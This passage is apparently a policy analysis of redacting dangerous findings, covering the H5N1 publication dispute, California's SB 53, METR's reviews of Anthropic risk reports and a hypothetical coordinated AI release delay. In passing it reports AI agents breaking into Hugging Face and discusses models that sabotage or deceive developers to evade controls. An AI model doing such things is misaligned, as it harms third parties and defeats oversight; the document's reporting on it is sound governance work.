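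In 2011 Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*. Until then, NIH had not realised that the results could help someone build a weapon. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight members began receiving them by courier on 12 October, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with two dozen non-voting members and advisers.

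The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced this on 20 December in a statement that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reproduces. NIH added that the government was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need. The recommendation was not binding. Fouchier's group disagreed with the request but still sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. In January, 36 flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in work on making the virus more transmissible, and they later extended it to a year.

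### The reversal

The WHO invited 22 people to Geneva in February 2012 to read the full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. From a public health perspective, they preferred publishing both in full, after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety.

The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It heard unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and a classified security briefing. One author also clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways, not when they caught it through the air.

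All the voting members now wanted Kawaoka's paper published in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority did not think the mutations in Fouchier's virus made it both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the virus appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain and that the paper would enable misuse in the near term.

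The health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

### Why the missing details had nowhere to go

The journal editors had agreed to consider leaving data out of the papers only if there were a way to share the full results privately with the relevant researchers, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

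Such a channel would have needed an organisation to hold the information, a way to vet present and future researchers, and penalties for passing the details on. It would also have needed to work across borders, because many of the laboratories tracking H5N1 were in countries where the virus was circulating. The Geneva group thought governments would first have to agree on security, access, governance and liability, and could not do so quickly.

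Export controls made the problem worse. These laws restrict sending abroad technology and technical information that could help make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while scientists share it openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that both American and Dutch controls took effect once the researchers agreed to withhold details. The board needed special licences before international experts at its March meeting could read the papers, and those experts had to return their copies. The Congressional Research Service adds that giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. A professor in Wisconsin might therefore need a licence to discuss restricted methods with a student from abroad.

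Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had cited "various legal and security impediments" to sharing the details with only some people. FOIA was probably among them. If NIH had collected the methods to distribute them, anyone could have requested the documents, and no FOIA exemption covers information merely because it is dangerous. The exemption for commercial secrets would have fit poorly, because a federal appeals court held in 1974 that an academic scientist's research design is not commercial information. Classifying the methods might have solved the FOIA problem, but it would have shut out most of the foreign laboratories the channel was meant to serve, and Fouchier had done his work in the Netherlands.

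Accounts differ on whether officials had given up on selective sharing by March. Imperiale understood that it would not be possible, but according to the board's November report, officials were still exploring it. Either way, no channel for it existed when the board voted, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from the people who could use them. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the members had stopped worrying about the details. The board also urged the government to build a channel for future cases, saying the need had "never been more apparent".

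Redaction might also have hidden less than its supporters hoped. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw his paper, and dozens of reviewers, board members and advisers had since read a draft. Nobody has shown that a full draft reached anyone dangerous. A more serious problem was that the techniques were not new, so the Geneva group thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what had been removed. Publishing the conclusion created what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and deleting the methods could not undo that. The deletions might still have stopped someone with less skill.

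### The arguments over publication

Members of the board argued for redaction in *Science* in January 2012. They judged the potential harm to be of "unusually high magnitude", because someone might use the details to build a virus that killed more people than the 1918 flu. They thought most of the benefit would come from knowing that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which health officials could prepare for without the details.

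Others thought scientists needed the recipe. Zimmer (2011), in *Should the New Flu Stay Secret or Does Secrecy Kill*, reports the virologist Vincent Racaniello's argument that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem. A list of approved readers would tend to exclude them because they have not yet worked on the subject.

A more immediate benefit was surveillance. Scientists had already found some of the same genetic changes separately in wild viruses, so laboratories that knew the full set could watch for them to appear together. The six dissenters replied that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and that focusing on the laboratory's list could distract from them. They also doubted that existing surveillance could catch a transmissible strain before it spread. Kawaoka himself suggested looking for the traits that make a virus dangerous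 instead of specific changes, which weakens the case that every laboratory needed the exact list.

The diplomatic argument against redaction was harder to answer. Under a WHO framework adopted in 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits of research on them. A country that had supplied samples might stop doing so if the United States withheld what scientists had learned from them. The resulting loss of early warning could have outweighed the value of the two papers. But this argument and the surveillance argument both support giving the details to public health laboratories, and do little to justify giving them to everyone. The papers were published in full partly because the government had no way to share the details selectively.

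According to the Congressional Research Service, *Nature*'s editors said after the dispute that they would not consider redacting key details from any paper or limiting access to selected readers in future. The editors of *Science* supported an international system to give access to readers with a need to know.

### Who was right?

Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, accused NIH of slanting the agenda of the March meeting and putting off the difficult policy questions. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that NIH said it had sent him the draft agenda and could find no comments from him. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Kawaoka thought the board had changed its mind because it better understood the work's value for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication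 of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

The board wrote in November 2012 that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak or an attack to either paper since then, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the majority right. Even if publication had raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, fourteen years without one would still be the most likely outcome.

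The debate has since moved from publishing such experiments to funding them. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways, such as by helping it spread more easily or infect new hosts, if it could seriously harm society. Work that might have such a result first needs a recommendation from an independent review body, and an earlier suspension of that work stays in force until the review system is ready. Journals can still decide what to publish, though the policy suggests that they consider stricter review.

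Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A funding ban is meant to prevent dangerous findings, so neither view settles whether redacting them was right in 2011. AI companies cannot avoid the problem that way, because they have to discover that a model is dangerous before they can agree to delay it.

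### Redacting a filing is easier than redacting a paper

Scientists publish their methods so that others can check and extend the work, and a paper without its methods loses much of its value to readers. Customers reading an antitrust filing mainly need to know who the parties are and what the agreement restricts. An agency could therefore delete the procedure that got a model to design a toxin and still leave customers nearly everything they need.

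The agency would also need to trust fewer people with the deleted text. The flu details had to reach laboratories around the world, whereas a few officials, a congressional committee and a technical evaluator could check an AI filing. These readers would still need legal access to the full text. A statute could name them and cite FOIA's Exemption 3, which would avoid the gap that NIH faced. Export controls could still restrict access if the evaluator employed foreign staff or if a British institute did the testing. Companies would need to obtain any licences before an emergency, because governments were slow to arrange access in the bird flu case.

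The board's November report also contains a usable test for what to delete. Its four conditions are that misuse could cause substantial harm, that the harm could come soon, that defences are missing or weak, and that someone could misuse the information with little further knowledge and readily available skills. A jailbreak that every developer has fixed, for example, would no longer meet the third condition. The board warned that a finding might justify restriction without meeting all four conditions, and that applying them takes judgement. The 12–6 vote suggests that even experts with the full text will sometimes disagree.

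An agency can restore a deleted passage later, but it cannot recall a published one. The flu papers came out about six months after the first recommendation, and that delay was a real drawback while bird flu was a live threat in nature. A customer reading an AI filing would lose much less by waiting six months for a test method, provided that the parties and the restriction were public from the start and the agency had to reconsider the deletion by a fixed date.

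The agency will sometimes have to withhold an AI finding as well as the method behind it. The board was willing from the beginning to disclose that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, because that warning helped health officials prepare. But a statement in an AI filing that a model has found a new way to attack power stations might help attackers more than defenders until the operators had repaired their systems. If the agency withheld that finding, outsiders would have to rely on the trusted readers to confirm that the danger was real.

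## California's frontier AI law: published documents with redactions

California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), lets companies decide what to redact, whereas the US government proposed the redactions in the bird flu case. Developers publish their safety documents without the parts they consider too sensitive, explain what they removed and keep the original. SB 53 grants no antitrust exemption and does not require companies to report their agreements with each other. But it shows what AI companies do when they must publish safety information and can choose which parts to withhold.

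### What companies publish and what they file in confidence

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest training runs reach. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

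| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days | Everyone |
| Transparency report | By the time a new model is released | Everyone |
| Summary of risks from a company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | State Office of Emergency Services |
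| Anonymised summary of incidents | Yearly from January 2027 | Legislature and governor |

A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A transparency report gives basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outsiders were involved.

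A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count. If two developers agreed to each withhold a model and tested each other's in the meantime, neither would have to publish a report. If their staff were using the models, the state should receive a summary of the risks, but customers would not see it.

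California's records law, the Public Records Act, comes closer than FOIA to exempting dangerous information. The Legislature amended it to exempt incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees who warn of a danger or a violation. The state constitution requires a justification for such limits, and the Legislature's was that these documents might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The exemption covers whole documents and, like the secrecy in the federal collaboration bill, has no end date.

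Officials may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after "strongly" considering the risks. The law includes no such permission for the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need may read. The office may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's. A developer that reported only to a federal agency would lose the state exemption and have to rely on FOIA's exemptions, unless Congress had written a new one.

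### Who decides what to remove

A developer may redact published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of the redacted material and justify the redaction, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the original for five years.

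These grounds cover both danger to the public and harm to the company. Developers must give a reason for redactions, which helps readers tell the two apart. If a developer cites only trade secrets when it redacts a test result, it is not claiming that publication would help an attacker.

No official has to approve a redaction, and the developer does not have to send the state the original. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and could presumably argue that an unnecessary redaction makes a document non-compliant. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's yearly revenue. The attorney general would need some reason to suspect the redaction, and might have only the company's own description of the redacted passage. The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading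 statements about catastrophic risk, which might deter them from inventing a justification, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Martinez points out in a law review post that the right to redact covers only published documents. She is concerned about companies that must comply with the law while bound by non-disclosure agreements with business partners. The limit helps people who rely on officials to check the companies, because incident reports cannot be redacted. Companies can still leave out detail, since the law requires only a "short and plain statement" of the incident.

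Published documents can be vague too. Analysts for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company that describes its practices in general terms has nothing to redact. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd's shipping agreement had the same weakness.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Verification is weakest for redactions because no public body routinely receives the removed text. The report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information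 about serious incidents. One of its thirteen authors now works for the office that receives incident reports, and another works for Anthropic.

### The law's first year

Anthropic published its framework under SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. By the following summer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority for decisions. The companies had left these elements out rather than redacting them.

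Anthropic's risk reports offer some of the clearest examples of redaction. Anthropic prepares them under its own safety policy and may not rely on them to comply with SB 53, but its practice is similar to what the law requires. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, Anthropic says it removed text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or that would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The full version was available to an internal team that tests the company's safety arguments, to technical employees more broadly, and to some outside reviewers.

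Other redactions are harder to assess. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists an appendix as "[Appendix redacted]", without its title, so readers can only guess at its subject from the neighbouring appendices, which concern security.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August 2026 edition withholds an incident. Claude, Anthropic's own model, had read the account and assessed it. The article lists the incident and an outside review among the things that would settle doubts about the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, now has the power to demand such a review but had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought the Trust should at least demand one next time. Outside review matters more for a withheld incident than for a redacted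 method, because the public cannot judge how serious an event was without knowing what happened.

The public can see less of the confidential reporting. Developers and members of the public file reports through a secure portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The first yearly summary is not due until January 2027, and a small number of reports could make its anonymized information identifiable, as in CFIUS's reports.

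The law also did not apply to the best-known incident of the year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third category requires that a catastrophic risk has actually occurred and caused harm. The fourth does not require harm, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An attack in which another company lost money and data would usually fall outside all four.

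On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose wider incident reporting and independent verification of the frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill requiring outside audits. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reported that the agencies' proposals, which appeared on 18 November, include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

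Newsom has also signed two laws on auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would have good reason to ask for the unredacted text, but the state could ensure this by requiring auditors to do so.

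### New York and the European Union

Other governments have adopted similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states have enacted modest proposals that follow what companies already do, while stricter ones have failed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, fits that pattern. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the state attorney general read a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish yearly reports. As a specialist office,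 it would be better placed than California's emergency planners to question a redaction.

The European Union, unlike California, puts disclosure to officials ahead of disclosure to the public. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models by the time they put the model on the market. These documents are unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise. The companies publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Europeans may therefore read less than Californians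 do, but the AI Office holds the text removed from the public version and can compare the two, provided it has enough skilled staff.

### METR reads the unredacted text

An independent organisation can also compare the two versions. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to do this for a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might, on their own initiative, act against human interests in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's review, as practice for possible future obligations.

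According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff saw the report with and without redactions, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic also answered a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement depended on, and follow-up questions on five subjects.

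METR reviewed the report's redactions, which were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that the removed text fell under the two reasons Anthropic gave, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's. It also considered whether any of them affected its disagreements with the report, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact.

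Two redactions did matter to METR's conclusions. They covered how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures but asked it to summarise what they were for. The published report now says that Anthropic gave METR this information. A company can therefore redact details and still tell readers what kind of evidence exists and who has seen it.

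METR's questions also improved the report. In the checklist, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which safety staff read for signs of trouble. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the redacted and unredacted versions could not have revealed this problem, because the first answer was a mistake rather than withheld information. An agency that wants to check an AI company's filing needs the power to ask questions as well as to read the redacted text.

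The check had limits. METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power, and it interviewed only one employee to see whether the company's answers matched what staff believed. It could not publish the answers to the checklist. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication to prevent leaks but changed nothing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it published three significant and nine minor issues with Anthropic's argument.

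A second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered the Opus 4.6 report and examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR could correct a label without revealing the redacted text, and readers of the public version could not have made any of these corrections.

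At least four of the five redactions seem to have protected Anthropic's business more than the public. METR accepted them because disclosure would have done the company some harm and the public would have learned little about the risk. That standard is sensible for a voluntary report, but the government could fairly expect companies to disclose more commercial information in return for an antitrust exemption.

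Omissions are harder to catch than redactions because no black bar marks them. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the experiments in its evidence had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability, and that an automatic check had failed to run on 4 percent of its training tasks. Neither fact was in the public report. METR mentioned both in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included all the information it had shared privately.

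METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered a section that had no redactions. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, relying heavily on a survey of 16 staff. It wrote that no participant thought the model met its threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one participant had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR thought the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It called the report's own evidence inadequate.

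METR was able to publish that criticism, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. If it had, readers would not have seen the criticism, though METR was allowed to say that a review was under way. METR hopes to limit the veto power to redactions in future.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which participating companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR called the arrangement an improvement on earlier ones but said it was not designed for robust accountability. California's rule on redactions is stricter, because a developer must describe every one. A reviewer chosen by a regulator, with a legal right to the documents,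 would combine METR's access to non-public information with California's requirement to describe redactions.

### What chemical companies called confidential

American chemical regulation shows how often companies claim secrecy when nothing discourages them from doing so. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, and it may mark information in the notice as confidential. GAO reported in June 2005 that, according to the EPA, companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 percent of these notices.

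That figure alone does not prove abuse, because a notice about a product not yet on sale will often contain a real trade secret, and claiming one line as confidential counts the same as claiming the whole document. The results of the EPA's challenges are more revealing. An EPA official told GAO that the agency challenged about 14 claims a year and that companies withdrew nearly all of them. The EPA had picked claims that looked doubtful, so most other claims may have been sound. But companies had evidently made some claims they were unwilling to defend, and the agency lacked the staff to find the rest.

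Since Congress changed the rules in 2016, companies must justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and protection expires after ten years unless they justify the claims again. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most others. It can also share confidential information with state governments, and with doctors and emergency workers who need it. Claims about some kinds of information, such as manufacturing processes and sales, still need no justification at the start and do not expire after ten years.

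SB 53 already requires a justification with each redaction, as the 2016 reforms do for most chemical claims, but it has no equivalent of the reforms' review or expiry date. Reviewing only a sample of redactions can still catch a developer that makes several unjustified ones. If a developer makes five and each has a one-in-four chance of review, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. Sampling would deter a company only if being caught led to something worse than having to restore the passage, such as a fine or a review of all its other redactions.

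Wrongly publishing a chemical company's confidential information mostly costs the company money, but an AI company's redaction might conceal a way to build a weapon. A reviewer should therefore read the original in private and hear the company's objections before publishing anything. California also has an easier job than the EPA because it oversees a handful of large developers, while the EPA handles hundreds of new chemicals a year. If the developers' reports contain about as many redactions as Anthropic's did, a small expert staff could read every redacted passage.

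Ten years is also too long for most AI secrets, some of which are outdated within weeks, so each redaction needs its own review date. The only time limit in SB 53 instead lets a developer delete the original text after five years, and after that nobody could check whether the redaction was justified.

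## One coordinated release delay filed under each regime

To compare the disclosure rules, this section applies them all to the same hypothetical agreement. Three AI developers, A, B and C, hire an outside evaluator to test their new models before release. The evaluator uses private questions to measure how much a model would help someone develop a biological weapon. If a model scores above an agreed threshold, the evaluator notifies all three companies, and for 90 days none of them may release that model or a comparable one.

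The companies sign on 1 March 2027, the day after A's newest model crosses the threshold, so the first delay starts immediately. Counting 1 March as day 0, it ends on day 90, 30 May.

### The proposal behind the agreement

The agreement is a milder form of Alaga and Schuett's 2023 coordinated pausing scheme, in which every developer pauses similar work when one model fails a test. Under the full scheme, as Felstead describes it, the developer of the model that failed also stops training it, all the developers stop publishing related research, and they resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

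A, B and C may keep training their models during the delay, which ends on a set date whether or not anyone has removed the danger. Customers can check a date more easily than a safety threshold, but A could release the same dangerous model on day 91 without breaking the contract. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Here a test score triggers the delay, it lifts on the set date, and the evaluator adjudicates.

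Alaga and Schuett's scheme would ban publishing related research, which would keep a dangerous finding from attackers. The ban would also keep it from customers, though competitors would know, so a filing might be the customers' only official source.

### How the degree of commitment changes the risk

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead finds more antitrust risk in those that bind the developers to each other. A voluntary pause carries little antitrust risk but might not happen. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused.

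A, B and C have chosen the riskiest version, a contract between competitors. They could instead have used a mutual auditor, with each company signing a separate contract with the auditor and promising to pause if any of the three failed a test. Felstead considers this more defensible, although A's failed test would still keep B's model off the market.

In the remaining version, the law requires the pause. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the secretary ordered all three companies to stop, they would need neither an exemption nor a filing, but customers would have as much reason to want to read the order as they would a filing.

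Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work would also prove that an agreement exists. The evaluator's message to B and C, the companies' duty to act on it and any penalty for breaking the agreement would all help a plaintiff. Without an exemption, a filing would give DOJ most of its case, so A, B and C would be unwise to make one. Private suits are also a real possibility. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress.

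Companies that expected the mutual-auditor version to survive a lawsuit might never file it. The public would then learn less about this version than about the others, even though its legality is the least settled. An exemption law could reduce this problem by treating parallel contracts with one auditor as a single agreement that companies must file to get protection.

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption and preferred guidance, including business review letters. A letter would put the plan on the public record. But DOJ may decline to state its intentions, and a favourable answer would not bind a future DOJ or A's customers.

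### Who would learn what, and when

Only the 2026 bill was written for agreements like this one. The research venture law excludes restrictions on output, and the other laws deal with different subjects. The table assumes that Congress applied each set of rules to AI delays unchanged and that the companies filed as late as the law allowed. "Nobody" means nobody outside the three companies and their evaluator.

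| Rules | Existence | Parties | Restrictions | Safety finding | Security practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping agreements | Public, about day 7 | Public, about day 7 | Public in full, about day 7 | Test and threshold public if the contract states them; result to the agency in confidence | Public if the contract describes them |
| Research ventures | Public by day 120 | Public by day 120 | Public in general terms by day 120 | Nobody | Nobody |
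| Section 708 | Public at least 7 days before the first drafting meeting | Officials before day 0; public if the sponsor lists them | Public on approval, if the sponsor follows FEMA's practice | Officials, at meetings | Officials, at meetings |
| Section 405 | Health secretary, DOJ, FTC and Homeland Security, before the first meeting | The same officials | DOJ and FTC, on filing | Officials, at meetings | Officials, at meetings |
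| 2015 cyber law | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Foreign investment review | Officials on filing; congressional leaders after the review; public only in yearly totals | Officials; congressional leaders after the review | Officials; congressional leaders in a briefing; public learns only the kinds of promise | Officials; congressional leaders in a briefing | Officials; congressional leaders in a briefing |
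| 2026 bill | DOJ, before the delay starts | DOJ, before the delay starts | DOJ, before the delay starts | DOJ, before the delay starts | Nobody, unless the companies volunteer them |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Public in summary when A releases the model, day 90 at the earliest | Public in general terms |

Under the research venture rules, the public notice could appear after the delay had ended. The companies would have 90 days from signing, until 30 May, to notify the government. If they filed on the last day, DOJ or the FTC would then have 30 days, until 29 June (day 120), to publish the notice. DOJ has taken between 14 and 64 days to publish MLCommons' filings, so the notice might appear between day 104 and day 154.

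The companies could file on day 0 but would have little reason to, because the limit on damages, once in effect, apparently covers earlier conduct too. Waiting would expose them to triple damages only if someone sued first, and few customers would sue over an agreement they had never heard of.

The shipping rules have the opposite fault, because they would reveal the agreement promptly but grant immunity late. The normal 45-day wait would last until 15 April, halfway through the delay, and A, B and C would have no immunity if they held back their models under the contract before then. If the agency asked for more information and the process took as long as it did for Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, the agreement would take effect on day 101, eleven days after the delay was due to end. The agency could instead shorten the wait to 14 days after the notice, or about day 21, but the companies would depend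 on its willingness to do so.

Government-led procedures would work only if officials had prepared them in advance, because some can take as long as the 90-day delay itself. FEMA published its COVID-19 agreement 97 days after announcing the first public meeting about it. For the nuclear fuel consortium, DOJ made its finding 25 days after the draft agreement. The Attorney General's review under section 405 would take three to five weeks, and a full foreign investment review can last 90 days.

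The 2026 bill avoids this problem because the companies could file and start the delay within the hour. But it would keep the agreement secret long after the emergency. Suppose a medical software firm signs a one-year contract for B's older model on day 60, unaware that B has a better one ready. The firm could have read the agreement in March under the shipping rules, and it might find a vague notice in June under the research rules. Under the bill, it would never find a notice.

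### A tiered filing

Felstead proposes that Congress allow companies to agree on output restrictions through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". Such a process could divide the filing into parts with different readers and dates. DOJ could not create this system alone because, according to the legal analysis on Mondaq, an agency's policy statement cannot create a new statutory exemption.

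For A, B and C, the timetable might be:

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 0 | The companies file a public notice and a sealed annex, and the delay starts |
| 8 March | 7 | DOJ publishes the notice and sends Congress a copy of the whole filing |
| 22 March | 21 | A technical agency advises DOJ and the FTC whether the finding justifies the delay |
| 31 March | 30 | An independent reviewer decides which parts of the annex must stay sealed |
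| 30 May | 90 | The delay ends |
| 29 June | 120 | DOJ publishes the dates on which the delay began and ended |
| 1 March 2028 | 366 | The rest of the annex becomes public, except passages that the reviewer agrees to seal for another year |

The public notice could be very short:

> A, B and C have agreed that if an independent evaluator finds that a model exceeds a set threshold for help with biological weapons, they will all withhold that model and any comparable one from release for up to 90 days. The agreement does not restrict prices, customers, hiring or any other product.

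This notice discloses that the agreement exists, who the parties are and what it restricts, but not whether any model has crossed the threshold. The dates of the delay come out on day 120, no sooner than under the slowest lawful research notice, but by then customers would have had the names and terms for almost four months. They could also have complained to DOJ about the terms during the delay.

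The sealed annex would contain the full contract, the test result, the kind of help the model gave, the companies' security measures and an estimate of the effect on customers. The test questions and the model's answers would stay with the evaluator instead, and officials would go there to read them.

DOJ would share the annex with the FTC, which receives nothing under the 2026 bill. Felstead describes a 2025 draft exemption by the Law Reform Institute that would have let both agencies seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct. Restoring that power would give the FTC a reason to read the annex carefully.

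Neither agency is equipped to judge a biology test. One of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors thought that weighing competitive harm against other benefits was "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". A technical agency could at least tell the two agencies whether the danger was real and whether 90 days was a reasonable time to deal with it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department is the obvious candidate. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress had never formally authorised the centre, which the commerce secretary had renamed the year before. The draft would have put it in statute with $100 million a year for three years. Congress should settle the centre's status before giving it confidential information.

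The reviewer of redactions should be independent of the companies. The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI developers, and DOJ could choose one of them at random as the reviewer. The reviewer could ask the questions the biosecurity board asked in the bird flu case, such as whether defences exist and how much skill misuse would take. Passages whose redaction protected only a company's reputation would become public after the company had a chance to object before a judge.

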